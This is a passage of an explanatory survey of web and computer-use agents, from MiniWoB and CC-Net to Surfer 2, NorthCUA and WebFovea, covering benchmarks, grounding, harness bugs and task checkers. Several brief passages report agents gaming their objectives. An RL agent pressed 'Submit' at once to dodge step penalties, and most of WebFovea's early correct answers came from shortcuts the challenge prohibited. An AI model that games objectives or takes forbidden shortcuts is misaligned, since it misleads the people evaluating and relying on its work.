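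The agent also passed information between neighboring elements of the DOM. Without this, it could not solve a checkbox task, because many elements had identical attributes and differed only in their neighbors. It reached a 100% success rate on most of the tasks that Jia and colleagues tried, including a date picker that earlier agents had failed even with demonstrations. A single agent trained on nine tasks at once needed about half as much experience as nine separate agents, an early sign that practice on one task could help with another.

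Gur, Rueckert and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Navigate the Web*, made the reward less sparse. Their main test was a flight form with 14 million possible instructions. With too little help, the agent never completed it and often learned to press "Submit" immediately, since each extra step cost a small penalty. Three additions made the form easier to learn:

- **An easier start.** At first, a program that knew the answer filled in most of the form and left the rest to the agent. Over the course of training it filled in less and less.
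- **Reward for partial progress.** The agent gained a third of a point for each of the three fields it got right. Together with a direct comparison of the words in the instruction and on the page, this solved the form completely.
- **Invented tasks.** A simple program filled in the form at random, and a second model wrote the instruction that the result would have satisfied. It got the instruction right 96% of the time, and an agent that trained on these invented tasks reached 99% on the real ones.

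The first two additions require someone who knows the correct final state of the page and can check each field against it. This is easy for researchers who built the page, but someone would have to write a new check for the clinic's website and for each website after it.

### CC-Net: human level, with 6,300 hours of demonstrations

Humphreys and colleagues at DeepMind went back to the mixture of imitation and reinforcement learning that Shi and colleagues had started with. Their main change was to collect far more data. They paid 77 people to record over 2.4 million demonstrations of 104 MiniWoB++ tasks, which took about 6,300 hours, compared with the 17 hours that Shi and colleagues had collected.

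The agent, CC-Net, received a screen image of 165 by 220 pixels, the instruction, the DOM and a list of the text strings that the task required, such as the departure city and the date. It could use a mouse and keyboard as a person would, and it also had a command that typed one of those strings in full. It trained on all the tasks at once, with equal weight on imitating human demonstrations and on earning reward. The researchers first removed the roughly 5% of demonstrations that failed.

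CC-Net matched the average human score across the 104 tasks. It did much worse when trained with either imitation or reinforcement learning alone. It solved a full flight booking task with over 1.9 billion possible variations, so it can't have memorized every answer.

CC-Net's results were uneven across tasks. It scored zero on two of them. One was a memory game that flashed a sequence of buttons faster than the agent looked at the screen. The other required it to delete a file by typing commands. It beat people by the widest margin at catching moving items, where network delays probably hindered the human participants.

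Humphreys and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see what it depended on:

| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Use a thousandth of the demonstrations, about 6 hours | No significant gain over reinforcement learning alone |
| Remove the DOM | Performance fell by 75% |
| Remove the image | A much smaller drop |
| Remove the list of text strings | The agent learned to drag text from the instruction into the form |
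| Replace mouse and keyboard with actions on DOM elements | Worse, partly because the agent could no longer drag or click at a point in a drawing |

Performance kept rising with more data, up to the full dataset, so Humphreys and colleagues concluded that earlier work had mainly lacked human demonstrations. They did only one training run per setting, so small differences between settings may be chance, but the effects of the DOM and of the amount of data are too large for that to matter much.

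### Why it stopped at small pages

Human-level performance on MiniWoB++ did not produce an agent that could move a dentist appointment on an unfamiliar website. One reason is the amount of data needed. CC-Net used about 60 hours of demonstrations per task. At that rate, ten tasks on each of a thousand websites would take 600,000 hours, or about 300 years of full-time work, and some of the websites would change during collection.

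Humphreys and colleagues answered this objection by arguing that the data has to be collected only once, and that their dataset was orders of magnitude smaller than those used to train language models. They also found that CC-Net learned much faster when it trained on all the tasks together, so the ten-thousandth task would probably need far less than 60 hours. But this experiment measured how fast the agent learned tasks it was training on, not whether it could do a new task with no training, as the clinic's website would require.

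The agent also knew very little language. CC-Net had a vocabulary of 370 words, and all other words shared 1,000 slots. It could learn to take a name from the instruction and find it on the page, which is most of what a MiniWoB form requires. But it had no general knowledge from which to infer that a patient who wants to "push back my cleaning" should look for a link called "My appointments". MiniWoB++ instructions come from templates, and Humphreys and colleagues acknowledged that the benchmark "hides the complexity" of working out what a person wants. They suggested large language models as a way to supply that ability.

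MiniWoB's pages are also easy to read. Each has roughly 10 to 50 elements, and even the shapes in drawings appear in the DOM, which is why CC-Net did so well without the image. On a real website with a calendar drawn as a single graphic, CC-Net would have had to rely on pixels alone, its weakest setting.

Finally, the reward came from code that checked each attempt immediately and correctly. Real websites rarely provide such a check, and an agent can't practice on them thousands of times without making thousands of real bookings. World of Bits avoided real bookings by using recorded sites, but someone still had to record each site and define success for each task.

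### Was it too early?

In the interview *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away* (Patel, 2025), Karpathy, one of the creators of World of Bits, said the project had been "way too early, so early that we shouldn't have been working on that". He argued that an agent that presses keys and clicks at random gets too little reward to learn from, and will use a vast amount of computing power without making progress. In his view, the agents of 2016 lacked the representations, or internal knowledge of language and the world, that a neural network gains from training on large amounts of text. Today's computer-use agents start from a language model that already has these representations.

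The odds of succeeding by random clicking support the first part of his explanation. So does OpenAI's report, when it launched Universe, that some browser tasks were too hard to explore by reinforcement learning but could be solved by imitating people.

His account is too pessimistic about small pages, where better network designs and more demonstrations were enough. DOM-Q-Net learned most of its tasks from reward alone, without demonstrations or a language model. CC-Net then reached human level with the same basic method that had given disappointing results in 2017.

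The case for representations is much stronger on unfamiliar websites, where the agent has to know what ordinary words and buttons mean before earning any reward. *From Imitation to Discrimination* (2026) gives this some indirect support. It trained web agents on recorded examples, then refined them in further stages that included reinforcement learning. Agents that got too little training on the examples never caught up, which suggests that the later stages improved the use of existing knowledge but could not supply what was missing. However, the experiment varied the amount of training on web tasks and did not compare agents with and without a language model.

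Karpathy's conclusion that nobody should have worked on the problem is harder to accept, because World of Bits supplied a set of automatically checked tasks that researchers kept using after their methods changed. *A Zero-Shot Language Agent for Computer Control with Structured Reflection* (2023) describes several groups testing off-the-shelf language models on MiniWoB++ by prompting them instead of training them on its pages.

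## What did language models change?

CC-Net, the strongest of the MiniWoB agents, was trained only on those small pages. From 2021, researchers started with language models instead. These models are first pretrained to predict missing or upcoming words in a very large collection of text, much of it from the web. Developers can then fine-tune a model by training it further on examples of a particular task, or prompt it by putting instructions and perhaps a few examples in its input, without changing the model.

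Current agents score far higher than the agents that researchers built this way between 2021 and 2024. The earlier experiments are still useful because several of them compared the same agent with and without pretraining.

### What a pretrained model already knows

A pretrained model has processed a great deal of text about how websites work, so it can predict that a booking is probably behind a link called "My appointments", and that a confirmation page should follow a click on "Confirm change", even if it has no record of the clinic's website. Zheng, Gou and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4V(ision) is a Generalist Web Agent, if Grounded*, tested GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images as well as text. They found that it could describe the result of clicking a given button. It could also supply the code for the airport in Los Cabos, SJD, which a flight form may require but an instruction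 rarely contains.

The model can also interpret instructions that no template produced, such as "push back my cleaning".

Finally, the model can write a plan before it acts and revise it when something goes wrong. In one of Zheng and colleagues' examples, GPT-4V identified a phone number in the wrong format and described how to correct it. A MiniWoB agent could learn to recover from an error like that only if the same error came up in training.

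None of this teaches a model the commands it needs to operate a particular browser. The first agents learned those commands from demonstrations.

### WebGPT: a browser for answering questions

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues at OpenAI (2021) built a text-only browser and fine-tuned GPT-3, then the company's main language model, to answer questions using the browser. Most of the questions came from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

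At each step, the model received the question, part of the current page as text and a short summary of its progress. It replied with one command, such as searching, following a link, scrolling or quoting a passage. The browser saved each quoted passage along with the page's title. When the model stopped browsing, it wrote an answer using the saved passages as its source material and references.

The model learned the commands from about 6,000 human demonstrations. Nakano and colleagues also had people choose the better of two answers about 21,500 times, and used most of these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people would prefer. They used its predictions either as a reward for reinforcement learning or to pick the highest-scoring of 64 generated answers. Judges preferred the reinforcement-learning answers to those from the model trained only on demonstrations 58% of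 the time, and preferred the best-of-64 answers to them 68% of the time. Combining the two methods added little.

The best version of WebGPT gave answers that beat those of the human demonstrators, who had used the same browser, in 56% of comparisons. But the browser had no command for filling in a form on a website, so WebGPT could have looked up the clinic's opening hours but not moved the appointment.

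### WebShop: choosing and buying

In *WebShop*, Yao, Chen and colleagues (2022) built a practice online shop with about 1.18 million products copied from Amazon. Crowdworkers wrote 12,087 instructions for the agent to follow. One asks for black-and-blue sneakers that are good in the rain, have puffy soles and cost less than $90. The agent searches, opens products, selects options such as size and color, and finishes by clicking "Buy".

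A program then scores the purchase:

reward = type match × (attributes met + options met + price met) / (attributes requested + options requested + 1)

"Price met" is 1 if the product is within the budget and 0 otherwise. The type match reduces the reward for the wrong kind of product, such as butter in place of a plant-based meat. The sneaker request has two attributes (waterproof and soft-soled), one option (the color), and a price limit, so the denominator is 4. A waterproof pair in the right color for $80, but with hard soles, earns 3/4.

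The agent used one pretrained model to write search queries and another to choose what to click. It learned from about 1,000 demonstrations.

| Shopper | Full completion |
|---|---|
| Rule: search for the instruction's exact words and buy the first result | 9.6% |
| Agent trained by imitation | 29.1% |
| The same agent after reinforcement learning | 28.7% |
| Average crowdworker | 50% |
| Best crowdworkers | 59.6% |

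When Yao and colleagues removed the language pretraining from the model that chose clicks, the imitation agent's success rate fell by nearly two-thirds. Reinforcement learning raised the average reward from 59.9 to 62.4 out of 100, but the agent visited about half as many pages before buying and selected the wrong options more often.

Most failures came from choosing badly among the search results. A program that knew the scoring rule and tried every result and option succeeded 85.4% of the time, even when it searched only for the instruction's exact words. People were also better than the agent at changing a search that wasn't working. One person looking for window shades 66 inches wide and high shortened the query to "66 x 66 blackout shades", because sellers tend to abbreviate "inches". The agent searched for a width of 65 inches and bought a shade without selecting any size.

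With no further training, the imitation agent completed 27% of 100 tasks on the real Amazon website and 21% on eBay. Part of the Amazon result was due to the site's own search engine, since the simple rule completed 19% of tasks there. The eBay result is better evidence that the agent's training carried over, because the rule completed only 7%.

### Reading HTML as text

WebShop's agents received a simplified text version of each page, and each new website would need its own program to produce one. In *Understanding HTML with Large Language Models*, Gur, Nachum and colleagues (2022) gave models the raw HTML instead. They trained each model on 12,000 MiniWoB demonstrations and compared it with a model of the same design that had not been pretrained.

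| Model | Success without pretraining | Success with pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| T5, 800 million parameters | 18.1% | 46.4% |
| LaMDA, 1 billion | 15.6% | 48.8% |
| T5, 3 billion | 11.1% | 51.8% |

T5's pretraining text contained no HTML or other code, so its gain must have come largely from ordinary language. Models without pretraining did about as well as pretrained ones only on tasks where they could match words in the instruction to words on the page, and they often wrote commands in an invalid format.

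The largest model also beat the version of CC-Net that learned only by imitation, with about a two-hundredth of the demonstrations, but agents that used reinforcement learning still scored higher. Real web pages were still too long for the language models. The largest one Gur and colleagues studied could take in 1,920 tokens at once.

### RCI: plan, criticize, improve

Kim, Baldi and McAleer (2023), in *Language Models can Solve Computer Tasks*, did without fine-tuning altogether. Their prompting method, Recursive Criticism and Improvement (RCI), has the model draft an answer, look for problems in it and write a better version. In one MiniWoB++ task, the agent has to find an email from Clarinda and reply with the text "Vel id at." RCI works through it like this:

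1. The model drafts a plan: open Clarinda's email, click "reply", click the text box, type the text and click "send".
2. The harness asks the model to find problems with the plan, then to write an improved one.
3. Before each action, the model reads the plan and the list of actions so far, and proposes what to do next. At the typing step, it proposed "Vel id at", without the final period.
4. The model revises the proposed action to fit the page's HTML. In this case it restored the period. In other tasks, this is where a phrase such as "the email from Bob" becomes a particular element on the page.
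5. If the action is in a format that the harness can't carry out, the model rewrites it, up to three times.

The prompt contained two or three demonstrations per task, compared with about 23,000 per task for CC-Net. RCI's scores on 54 tasks average about 91% with GPT-3.5, and about 94% when GPT-4 replaced it on some of the harder ones. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, RCI scored 41% higher than the 3-billion-parameter T5 agent, and only the full version of CC-Net did better. The two had quite different strengths:

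| Task | RCI | CC-Net |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a file by typing commands | 100% | 0% |
| Solve a simple algebra problem | 100% | 75% |
| Tick many named boxes | 94% | 71% |
| Play tic-tac-toe | 56% | 83% |
| Pick a word from a list of suggestions | 58% | 100% |
| Guess a number from 0 to 9 using feedback | 20% | 100% |

RCI did best on tasks where general knowledge helped. Its language model's pretraining text included file commands and algebra, while CC-Net had to learn them from the task pages. RCI did badly on long sequences of actions and on games that require thinking ahead. In the number game, its plan was to try every digit in turn, which took more than 50 actions, and it sometimes lost track of where it was in the sequence.

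These scores are somewhat inflated. Kim and colleagues left out several tasks whose pages were too long for the models, including flight booking and the date pickers, and shortened some email inboxes to between three and six messages. They also adjusted the method for individual tasks, so it took more human effort than the number of demonstrations suggests.

RCI's criticism step is less dependable than its name suggests. On a set of school math problems, RCI raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 78% to 85% when the harness used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Without those answers, accuracy fell to 73%, because the model sometimes found fault with correct answers. An agent working for a patient also has no correct answers to check against. On MiniWoB++, much of the benefit came from a simpler check on the format of commands, and removing it reduced success on the easier tasks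 by 60%.

### Mind2Web: tasks from real websites

A MiniWoB++ page has 28 elements on average, while the real pages collected for *Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) average 1,135. The researchers picked 137 websites popular in the United States, in areas such as travel, shopping and entertainment, and asked crowdworkers to propose realistic tasks for them. The workers saw some sample ideas from ChatGPT but had to come up with their own. They then recorded themselves doing each task, while software saved every page. After checking the recordings, the researchers kept 2,350 of the 2,411 tasks, with an average of 7.3 actions each.

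The pages were too long for language models to read in full, so Deng and colleagues split each step into two stages. On the clinic's website, the method would work like this:

1. A program removes hidden and meaningless elements, which roughly halves the page. A small language model gives each remaining element a score for how well it fits the instruction and the actions so far, and keeps the 50 best. The "Change" button should be among them, and the link to the clinic's privacy policy should not.
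2. A larger model answers a series of multiple-choice questions. Each offers five elements and "none of these". The elements it picks go into new groups until only one is left, and the model then says whether to click it, type into it or select an option.

Letting the model choose from a list worked much better than having it write out the target element. The best model, a fine-tuned one with 3 billion parameters, got these results:

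| Test | Correct steps | Full completion |
|---|---|---|
| New tasks on websites from the training data | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| New websites in familiar areas | 38.9% | 5.1% |
| New websites in unfamiliar areas | 39.6% | 2.9% |

Accuracy per step fell by about 13 points on new websites, but it fell no further when the subject was also new. An agent not trained on medical websites would therefore probably have more trouble with a clinic's particular menus and forms than with the idea of an appointment.

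Few tasks were completed in full because errors accumulate over several steps. On new websites, the first stage ranked the right element in its top 50 only 85% of the time, so even with a perfect second stage, only about a third of seven-step tasks would have been completed if errors were independent.

GPT-4 was a promising alternative. With three examples in its prompt and no training on the dataset, it got 30.1% of steps right on new websites, though the test covered only 50 tasks. GPT-3.5 did much worse, partly because it kept answering "none of these" on the grounds that the task could not be finished on the current page. That was often true, but the agent only had to take the next step toward finishing the task.

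### From HTML to screenshots

With models that accept images, agents could use a screenshot of a page instead of its lengthy HTML. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a page with 423 elements that takes 186,490 tokens as HTML but 1,445 as a screenshot.

*From Pixels to UI Actions* (Shaw, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) showed that an agent could work from screenshots alone. The agent, Pix2Act, started from a fairly small model (282 million parameters) that had learned to predict a page's simplified HTML from a partly covered screenshot, so its pretraining involved the appearance of web pages as well as language. The researchers then trained it on human demonstrations from the CC-Net project, covering 59 MiniWoB++ tasks. It scored an average of 66.5 out of 100, compared with 17.1 for the same network without pretraining.

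Shaw and colleagues improved Pix2Act further with tree search, a method also used by programs that play Go. The software tried different actions from the same starting page, looked ahead to see which led to reward, and saved the successful attempts. Training Pix2Act on those attempts made the next round of search more effective. Two rounds raised its score to 96.2, above that of human crowdworkers. By comparison, the earlier agent CC-Net had lost three-quarters of its performance without the DOM.

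Pretraining didn't make the agent general, though. When Shaw and colleagues left nine tasks out of the demonstrations, Pix2Act scored 28.3 on them, compared with 65.5 when it had trained on them. Without pretraining, it scored 7.6 on the tasks left out.

GPT-4V was a far larger model and needed no training on web tasks. Zheng and colleagues built an agent around it called SeeAct. The model first looks at a screenshot and describes the next action in words, such as clicking the "Find Your Truck" button on a rental site, and then has to find the matching element on the page. The researchers compared three automatic ways of finding the element with having a person pick it out from the description. The ranges cover three sets of 30 Mind2Web tasks.

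| How the agent finds the element | Correct steps |
|---|---|
| State the element's text and type, then search the DOM for a match | 12–19% |
| Give the label of a box drawn on the screenshot | 14–24% |
| Choose from a written list of candidates | 33–42% |
| A person finds it | 62–65% |

GPT-4V often described the right action but could not point to the right place to perform it. Zheng and colleagues examined 100 of these errors. In 54% of them, the model gave a box or label that didn't exist. In the rest, it found the right box but gave the wrong label.

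Zheng and colleagues also ran the agents on live websites, with a person watching to stop harmful actions and judge the results. SeeAct completed 51.1% of 90 tasks when a person found the elements and 37.8% when it used the list of candidates. A text-only GPT-4 agent completed 13.3%. These results suggest that choosing the action was a larger obstacle than grounding, which Zheng and colleagues emphasize as the main one. SeeAct completed 12 fewer tasks without a person's help in grounding, but it failed 44 even with that help.

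The same agent completed only 3.3% of those tasks when scored against Mind2Web's recordings. Each recording contains just one way to do a task, but a real website often allows several, so Mind2Web's figures for full completion greatly underestimate what an agent could do on a live website.

He, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *WebVoyager*, got better results from numbered boxes than SeeAct had. Their agent, also called WebVoyager, used a simple program to draw a numbered box around each button, link and field, and gave GPT-4V the screenshot along with each element's text and type. That text may explain the better results, though the two groups used different tasks. The model wrote a short thought before each action. Because a long series of old pages can confuse the model, the harness kept only the three most recent observations, but it kept all the thoughts and actions.

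WebVoyager completed 59.1% of 643 tasks on 15 live websites, compared with 40.1% for a text-only version that received just the accessibility tree. The text-only version did about as well on sites with dense text, such as GitHub, and slightly better on a recipe site. But the tasks mostly involved looking things up, and the benchmark excluded websites that required a login, while the dentist errand requires two logins.

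### ACT-1 and the early commercial hopes

The startup Adept had promised much more than this in September 2022, before GPT-4 or Mind2Web existed. Its *ACT-1* (2022) introduced a model for operating software and defined general intelligence as the ability to do anything a person can do at a computer. According to *ACT-1*, the model worked through a Chrome extension that gave it a custom version of each page and let it click, type and scroll.

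Spiria's *ACT-1, your new AI assistant* (2022) describes a video in which a user asks ACT-1 for a house in Houston for a family of four, with a budget of $600,000. ACT-1 adjusts the search settings on the property site Redfin until a suitable house appears. In another demonstration, one sentence replaced ten or more clicks in Salesforce, a program for managing customers. New Savanna's *The near future of AI is action driven* (2022) quotes a prediction by the company behind ACT-1 that within a few years people would mostly use computers through natural language instead of graphical interfaces.

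A good demonstration shows that an agent can do a task once, but a business also needs to know how often it fails. At the time of Adept's demonstration, the best agent on WebShop completed 29% of its tasks. Less than two years later, in June 2024, Adept's founders and part of its team left for Amazon, which also licensed the company's technology. Unreliable agents may not have been the only reason, since training large models was expensive. Still, Adept had started selling the idea well before published research came close to supporting it.

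### Did language models replace reinforcement learning?

By early 2024, language models seemed to have made reinforcement learning unnecessary for web agents. RCI, SeeAct and WebVoyager's agent all relied on prompting, without rewards or trial and error. Reinforcement learning had helped WebGPT less than picking the best of 64 answers, and it had slightly lowered the success rate on WebShop. Kim and colleagues placed their work in a growing literature suggesting that language models "might be all you need" for hard decisions.

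The alternative is Karpathy's view that language models supplied the knowledge that reinforcement learning had lacked. Pix2Act's results fit this view well. Pretraining raised its score from 17.1 to 66.5, and search guided by rewards raised it to 96.2. Shaw and colleagues didn't try the search without pretraining, so they did not show that the second gain depended on the first, but there is good reason to think it did. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has a 94% chance of getting at least one reward to learn from in eight attempts at a task, while an agent that clicks at random and succeeds once in 8,000 attempts has a 0.1% chance.

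However, knowledge of language was not always enough. Yao and colleagues found that a pretrained model in WebShop needed demonstrations of shopping before reinforcement learning. Without them, it did worse than a rule that bought the first result. Some tasks also did not require a language model, and DOM-Q-Net had already learned many of those in MiniWoB from reward alone.

With those qualifications, Karpathy's view explains the results better. Prompting dominated in 2023 and 2024 partly because real websites offered no rewards to learn from. Pix2Act's search required tasks that the software could generate endlessly, score automatically and restart at will, and Shaw and colleagues warned that many real websites would not allow this. But a model that is only prompted does not learn from its failures, and WebVoyager failed about 40% of its tasks. Developers later returned to reinforcement learning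 with practice websites and automatic judges, starting from models that already succeeded often enough to earn some reward.

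## How are today's computer-use agents built and trained?

As developers returned to reinforcement learning, they also rebuilt much of the harness. Four agents from 2025 and 2026 show the main designs. ByteDance's UI-TARS-2 (*UI-TARS-2 Technical Report*, 2025) is a single model trained for computer use. So is NorthCUA (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *NorthCUA Technical Report*, 2026), which comes in Nano, Mini and Pro sizes. H Company's Surfer 2 combines several existing models. WebFovea, built by one independent researcher, is a harness around a general-purpose model, Claude Opus 4.6.

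### What the agent sees and remembers

All four agents work mainly from screenshots. NorthCUA also receives information from the DOM in a browser, and WebFovea's harness reads the DOM to detect what each action did.

To shorten the history of a long task, UI-TARS-2 keeps its last few steps in full and compresses the earlier ones into summaries. NorthCUA's memory has three parts:

- **Recent screenshots.** On the older ones, the harness marks where the agent clicked or dragged, so that the model can connect each action with the change that followed. The newest screenshot has no marks.
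- **A summary of earlier work.** It lists goals, findings and unfinished steps, and leaves out old click positions, which may no longer be right. It also separates what the agent did from what it saw happen. In the dentist errand, "clicked Confirm change" and "the page reported that the appointment had moved" would be two different entries.
- **Notes.** The agent can write down a fact it will need later, such as the time 09:30, and replace the note if the fact changes.

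Zhang and colleagues did not test these parts separately, so it is unclear how much each one helps. There is some evidence that memory in general helps. Andreux and colleagues found that carrying information from one subtask to the next in Surfer 2 reduced the number of steps by 30–40%.

### Planning and finding the target

UI-TARS-2 and NorthCUA use one model for everything. At each step, the model writes a short thought and then an action, including the position of any click. Surfer 2 divides this work among several models. On the dentist errand, it would go like this:

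1. A planner, OpenAI's o3, splits the request into subtasks whose results can be checked, such as "move the appointment and report the new time" and "email the new time to Sam".
2. An executor, Claude Sonnet 4.5, takes one subtask and works through the screens. It describes each target in words, such as "the 'Change' button beside Tuesday 9 March".
3. A grounding model, H Company's own Holo1.5, turns the description into a screen position.
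4. When the executor reports that it has finished, a validator reads the history and the latest screenshots. If the page still lists 9 March, the validator's comments go back to the planner, which can change the plan.

The planner is optional. After trying different setups, Andreux and colleagues used it for websites but left it out for desktop and phone tasks.

They also replaced Holo1.5 with an older grounding model, UI-TARS 7B, and kept everything else the same. OSWorld here has 369 tasks on a Linux desktop, and AndroidWorld has 116 in phone apps.

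| Test | Success with Holo1.5 | Success with UI-TARS 7B |
|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 97.1% | 94.7% |
| OSWorld | 60.1% | 56.9% |
| AndroidWorld | 87.1% | 81.9% |

Model size may explain part of the difference on OSWorld and AndroidWorld, where Surfer 2 used a 72-billion-parameter version of Holo1.5. The 7-billion version scored 58.4% on OSWorld, 1.5 points above UI-TARS. Both are capable grounding models, so the comparison doesn't show that grounding no longer matters. Andreux and colleagues report that even the best grounding models fail on 5–8% of elements.

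A model learns grounding from screenshots, each paired with a description of one control and its position. The difficult cases are icons whose purpose isn't obvious. In a drawing program, for example, two icons may both show lines aligned to the left, but one aligns separate objects and the other aligns the text inside an object. To get accurate descriptions, Zhang and colleagues had an agent look up such icons in the program's online manual.

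The largest model, NorthCUA-Pro, found 92.1% of targets less than 16 pixels wide or tall in a test on professional software, while the smallest model found 53.4%. NorthCUA-Pro was less reliable when the requested control was not on the screen, correctly declining to give a position in 75.9% of cases and picking a place to click in the rest.

### WebFovea: a right decision and a wrong click

A model can choose the right target and locate it correctly but still miss, because the harness carries out the click. In *WebFovea*, Han (2026) describes this happening while he was preparing for the WebRetriever Challenge, a contest in which agents looked up facts on live websites using the sites' own menus and forms.

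In Han's first full run, the browser window was 1920 by 1080 pixels, but not one of 1,312 clicks landed to the right of pixel 1440 or below pixel 810. The service that ran the model had been shrinking each screenshot to about 1440 by 810 pixels before the model saw it. The model gave positions on the small image, and the harness used them on the full-size page. A button that the model saw at (284, 396) was really at

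(284 × 1920/1440, 396 × 1080/810) ≈ (379, 528),

so the harness clicked about 160 pixels away from it.

Han changed the harness so that it shrank the screenshots itself and scaled the model's click positions back up. The agent then clicked within 5 pixels of three targets it had previously missed by 122 to 189 pixels. It also completed 20 of 24 practice tasks, up from 8. That version included other changes, but Han credits most of the gain to the new click positions, because misplaced clicks had kept the agent repeating itself until it ran out of steps.

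He found failures at every point between the model and the page:

| Stage | What went wrong | Han's fix |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the model's reply | The model sometimes added a formatting marker, and the harness typed it into search boxes | Remove such markers |
| Carrying out the action | The browser drew a drop-down list outside the page, so it never appeared in the screenshot, and the model clicked the box nine times | A command that sets the option directly |
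| Reporting the result | A click inside an embedded chart worked, but the harness reported no change, so the model gave up on it | Check the embedded page as well |
| Showing the page | Some chart values appeared only under the mouse pointer | A command to hover |

The stray markers affected about 5% of runs, and nearly all of those failed. With the hover command, introduced together with the new click positions, the agent solved four of the five tasks that needed hovering.

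WebFovea came second in the challenge. Its score on 100 hidden tasks rose from 31 to 57 over four submissions, all with the same model. The first submission already included the correction to click positions, so the rise came from later changes, such as removing the markers and raising the step limit from 40 to 80. Han estimates that about 7 of the first 10 points gained came from completing more tasks before the time limit rather than from better answers.

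Each score comes from a single run on websites that can change from day to day, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. Han also did not submit the contest's original harness for comparison. With the same model, that harness solved none of ten practice tasks, so a low score can result from either a bad harness or a weak model.

### Sending several actions at once

An agent that sends one action per reply has to wait for the model after every action. Sending several actions at once, known as batching, avoids some of those waits. In the dentist errand, the agent could use one batch to click the address field, type Sam's address, click the message box and type the new time. It could not set the day and choose the time in the same batch, because the free times appear only after it sets the day.

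NorthCUA's harness allows batching, and so do some commercial models. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 1,000 desktop tasks. GPT-5.4 averaged 19.0 steps and completed 68.3% of the tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 31.5 steps and completed 64.4%. Wei and colleagues attribute GPT-5.4's shorter runs partly to batching, but they did not test the model without it.

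Batching actions is risky because the agent can't look at the screen between them. A harness can stop a batch when an action fails, but it may not detect that a click has opened the wrong form, and the remaining actions are then carried out in that form. Batching is therefore safest when the result of each action is predictable and easy to undo.

### Checking the result

An agent needs to know whether each action worked and whether the whole task is done. After every action, WebFovea's harness compares the page's address, amount of text and number of elements with their values before the action, and notifies the model if nothing has changed.

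That information alone was not enough. Han tried it on ten tasks in which the agent kept repeating the same useless action. The model referred to the messages in its reasoning but did not stop, and all ten tasks still failed. Han therefore set limits on some actions in the harness, where the model could not bypass them.

Surfer 2's validator checks both subtasks and whole tasks. Andreux and colleagues report that these checks caught 15–20% of errors before they affected later work. The validator is a language model that relies on the executor's history and screenshots, so it could confirm that the clinic's page showed a changed appointment, but it couldn't inspect the clinic's database.

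### One model or several?

The argument for a single model is that training can improve all of its abilities together. When an attempt fails, the same training procedure can correct the model whether it misread a page, chose a bad plan or missed a button. ByteDance argues that systems made of separate parts are brittle because they depend too much on rules that experts write for particular tasks.

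Andreux and colleagues reply that good results don't require new training if the parts work well together. A developer can also replace one part when a better model comes out. Surfer 2 scored 60.1% on OSWorld using only the screen, compared with 47.5% for UI-TARS-2 a month earlier. Surfer 2 relied on different and possibly stronger models, so the scores are not a clean test of the two designs. Small changes in the wording of its instructions to those models also moved accuracy by 5–10%.

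The case for a separate grounding model has weakened. After Han corrected the scaling, Claude Opus 4.6 could hit targets to within a few pixels without one. A separate planner or validator may still be useful, since a model might not notice its own mistakes.

### Should an agent click when it could write code?

Some agents use both the screen and code. UI-TARS-2 can click, type commands in a terminal, and call other software tools. On BrowseComp, a set of difficult research questions, it answered 7.0% of the English questions using only the screen and 29.6% when it could also use the tools. Andreux and colleagues mention another mixed agent, Agent S3, which hands jobs such as bulk edits to a coding agent. Agent S3 scored 69.9% on OSWorld, almost ten points more than Surfer 2.

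The main advantages of code are speed and exactness. Renaming 500 files takes one short program but hundreds of clicks. Wei and colleagues compared the two approaches on 343 tasks that an agent could do either way:

| Agent | Success | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, using the screen | 75.2% | 288 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, using the screen | 73.0% | 622 seconds |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, using commands and code | 67.2% | 141 seconds |

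With the same model, writing code was more than four times as fast as using the screen but somewhat less successful. These tasks may favor screen use, since Wei and colleagues designed them for agents that click. Aggarwal and Welleck had found differences of at most four points, in both directions.

Andreux and colleagues restrict Surfer 2 to the screen, partly because this gives it wider access. They also worry that letting agents use code inflates test scores, since an agent can use a shortcut that works in one program without learning to operate interfaces in general. Han saw this in an early version of WebFovea, which had a command to open any web address. In an audit, 58% of its correct answers came from shortcuts, such as querying a site's data service directly or using a search engine. The challenge prohibited these shortcuts, so Han removed the command.

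Such a shortcut spoils a test of screen control, but a user who only wants a correct figure may be happy with it. For ordinary work, an agent should probably use code where it works reliably and the screen everywhere else.

Learning to use tools can also help a model with tasks it must do through the screen alone. ByteDance trained a model on a mixture of screen-only tasks and tasks with tools. That model did better on the screen-only tasks than one trained only on those, even though it had seen half as many of them.

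### Making software that can be checked

Unlike MiniWoB's pages, ordinary programs have no built-in checks, so researchers have to make them. Wei and colleagues automated most of this work for 33 desktop programs, including browsers, office software and email:

1. A coding agent writes a checker for each program. The checker reads the program's actual state, for instance from its saved files, its settings database or the browser's debugging interface.
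2. The coding agent tests the checker on the running program, using both correct and incorrect results.
3. A strong computer-use agent attempts about 15 fairly easy tasks in the program. The checker and a model judge assess each result separately. If they disagree and the checker is at fault, the system repairs the checker without changing the task.
4. A language model proposes harder tasks. The system drops those that are too simple or that it can't prepare files for, adds any missing checks and creates the files that the task needs.

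The reward is then the number of checks passed divided by the total, with about seven checks per task on average.

The checker and the judge disagreed on 159 of 450 trial tasks. The checker was at fault in 76 of these, and the system repaired 68 of those. On a separate set of 120 tasks that people had also assessed, the repairs raised the checkers' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%.

The model judge matched human judgments on only 95 of these 120 tasks, while the checkers matched them on 113. Judges tend to miss errors that are small on the screen, such as two values typed into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighboring cells. Checkers can't always detect whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects the right boxes, so Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with such requirements. Agents that train only on checkable tasks will get less practice at work that depends on appearance.

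Wei and colleagues used their tasks only to test agents, but Zhang and colleagues built similar ones to train NorthCUA. One of their methods starts from a task that already has a good checker, then changes the request, the starting files and the checker together. Before using the new task, they test the checker on prepared results. If the request is to approve some records and export a summary, for example, the checker must reject a result that has the approvals but no summary.

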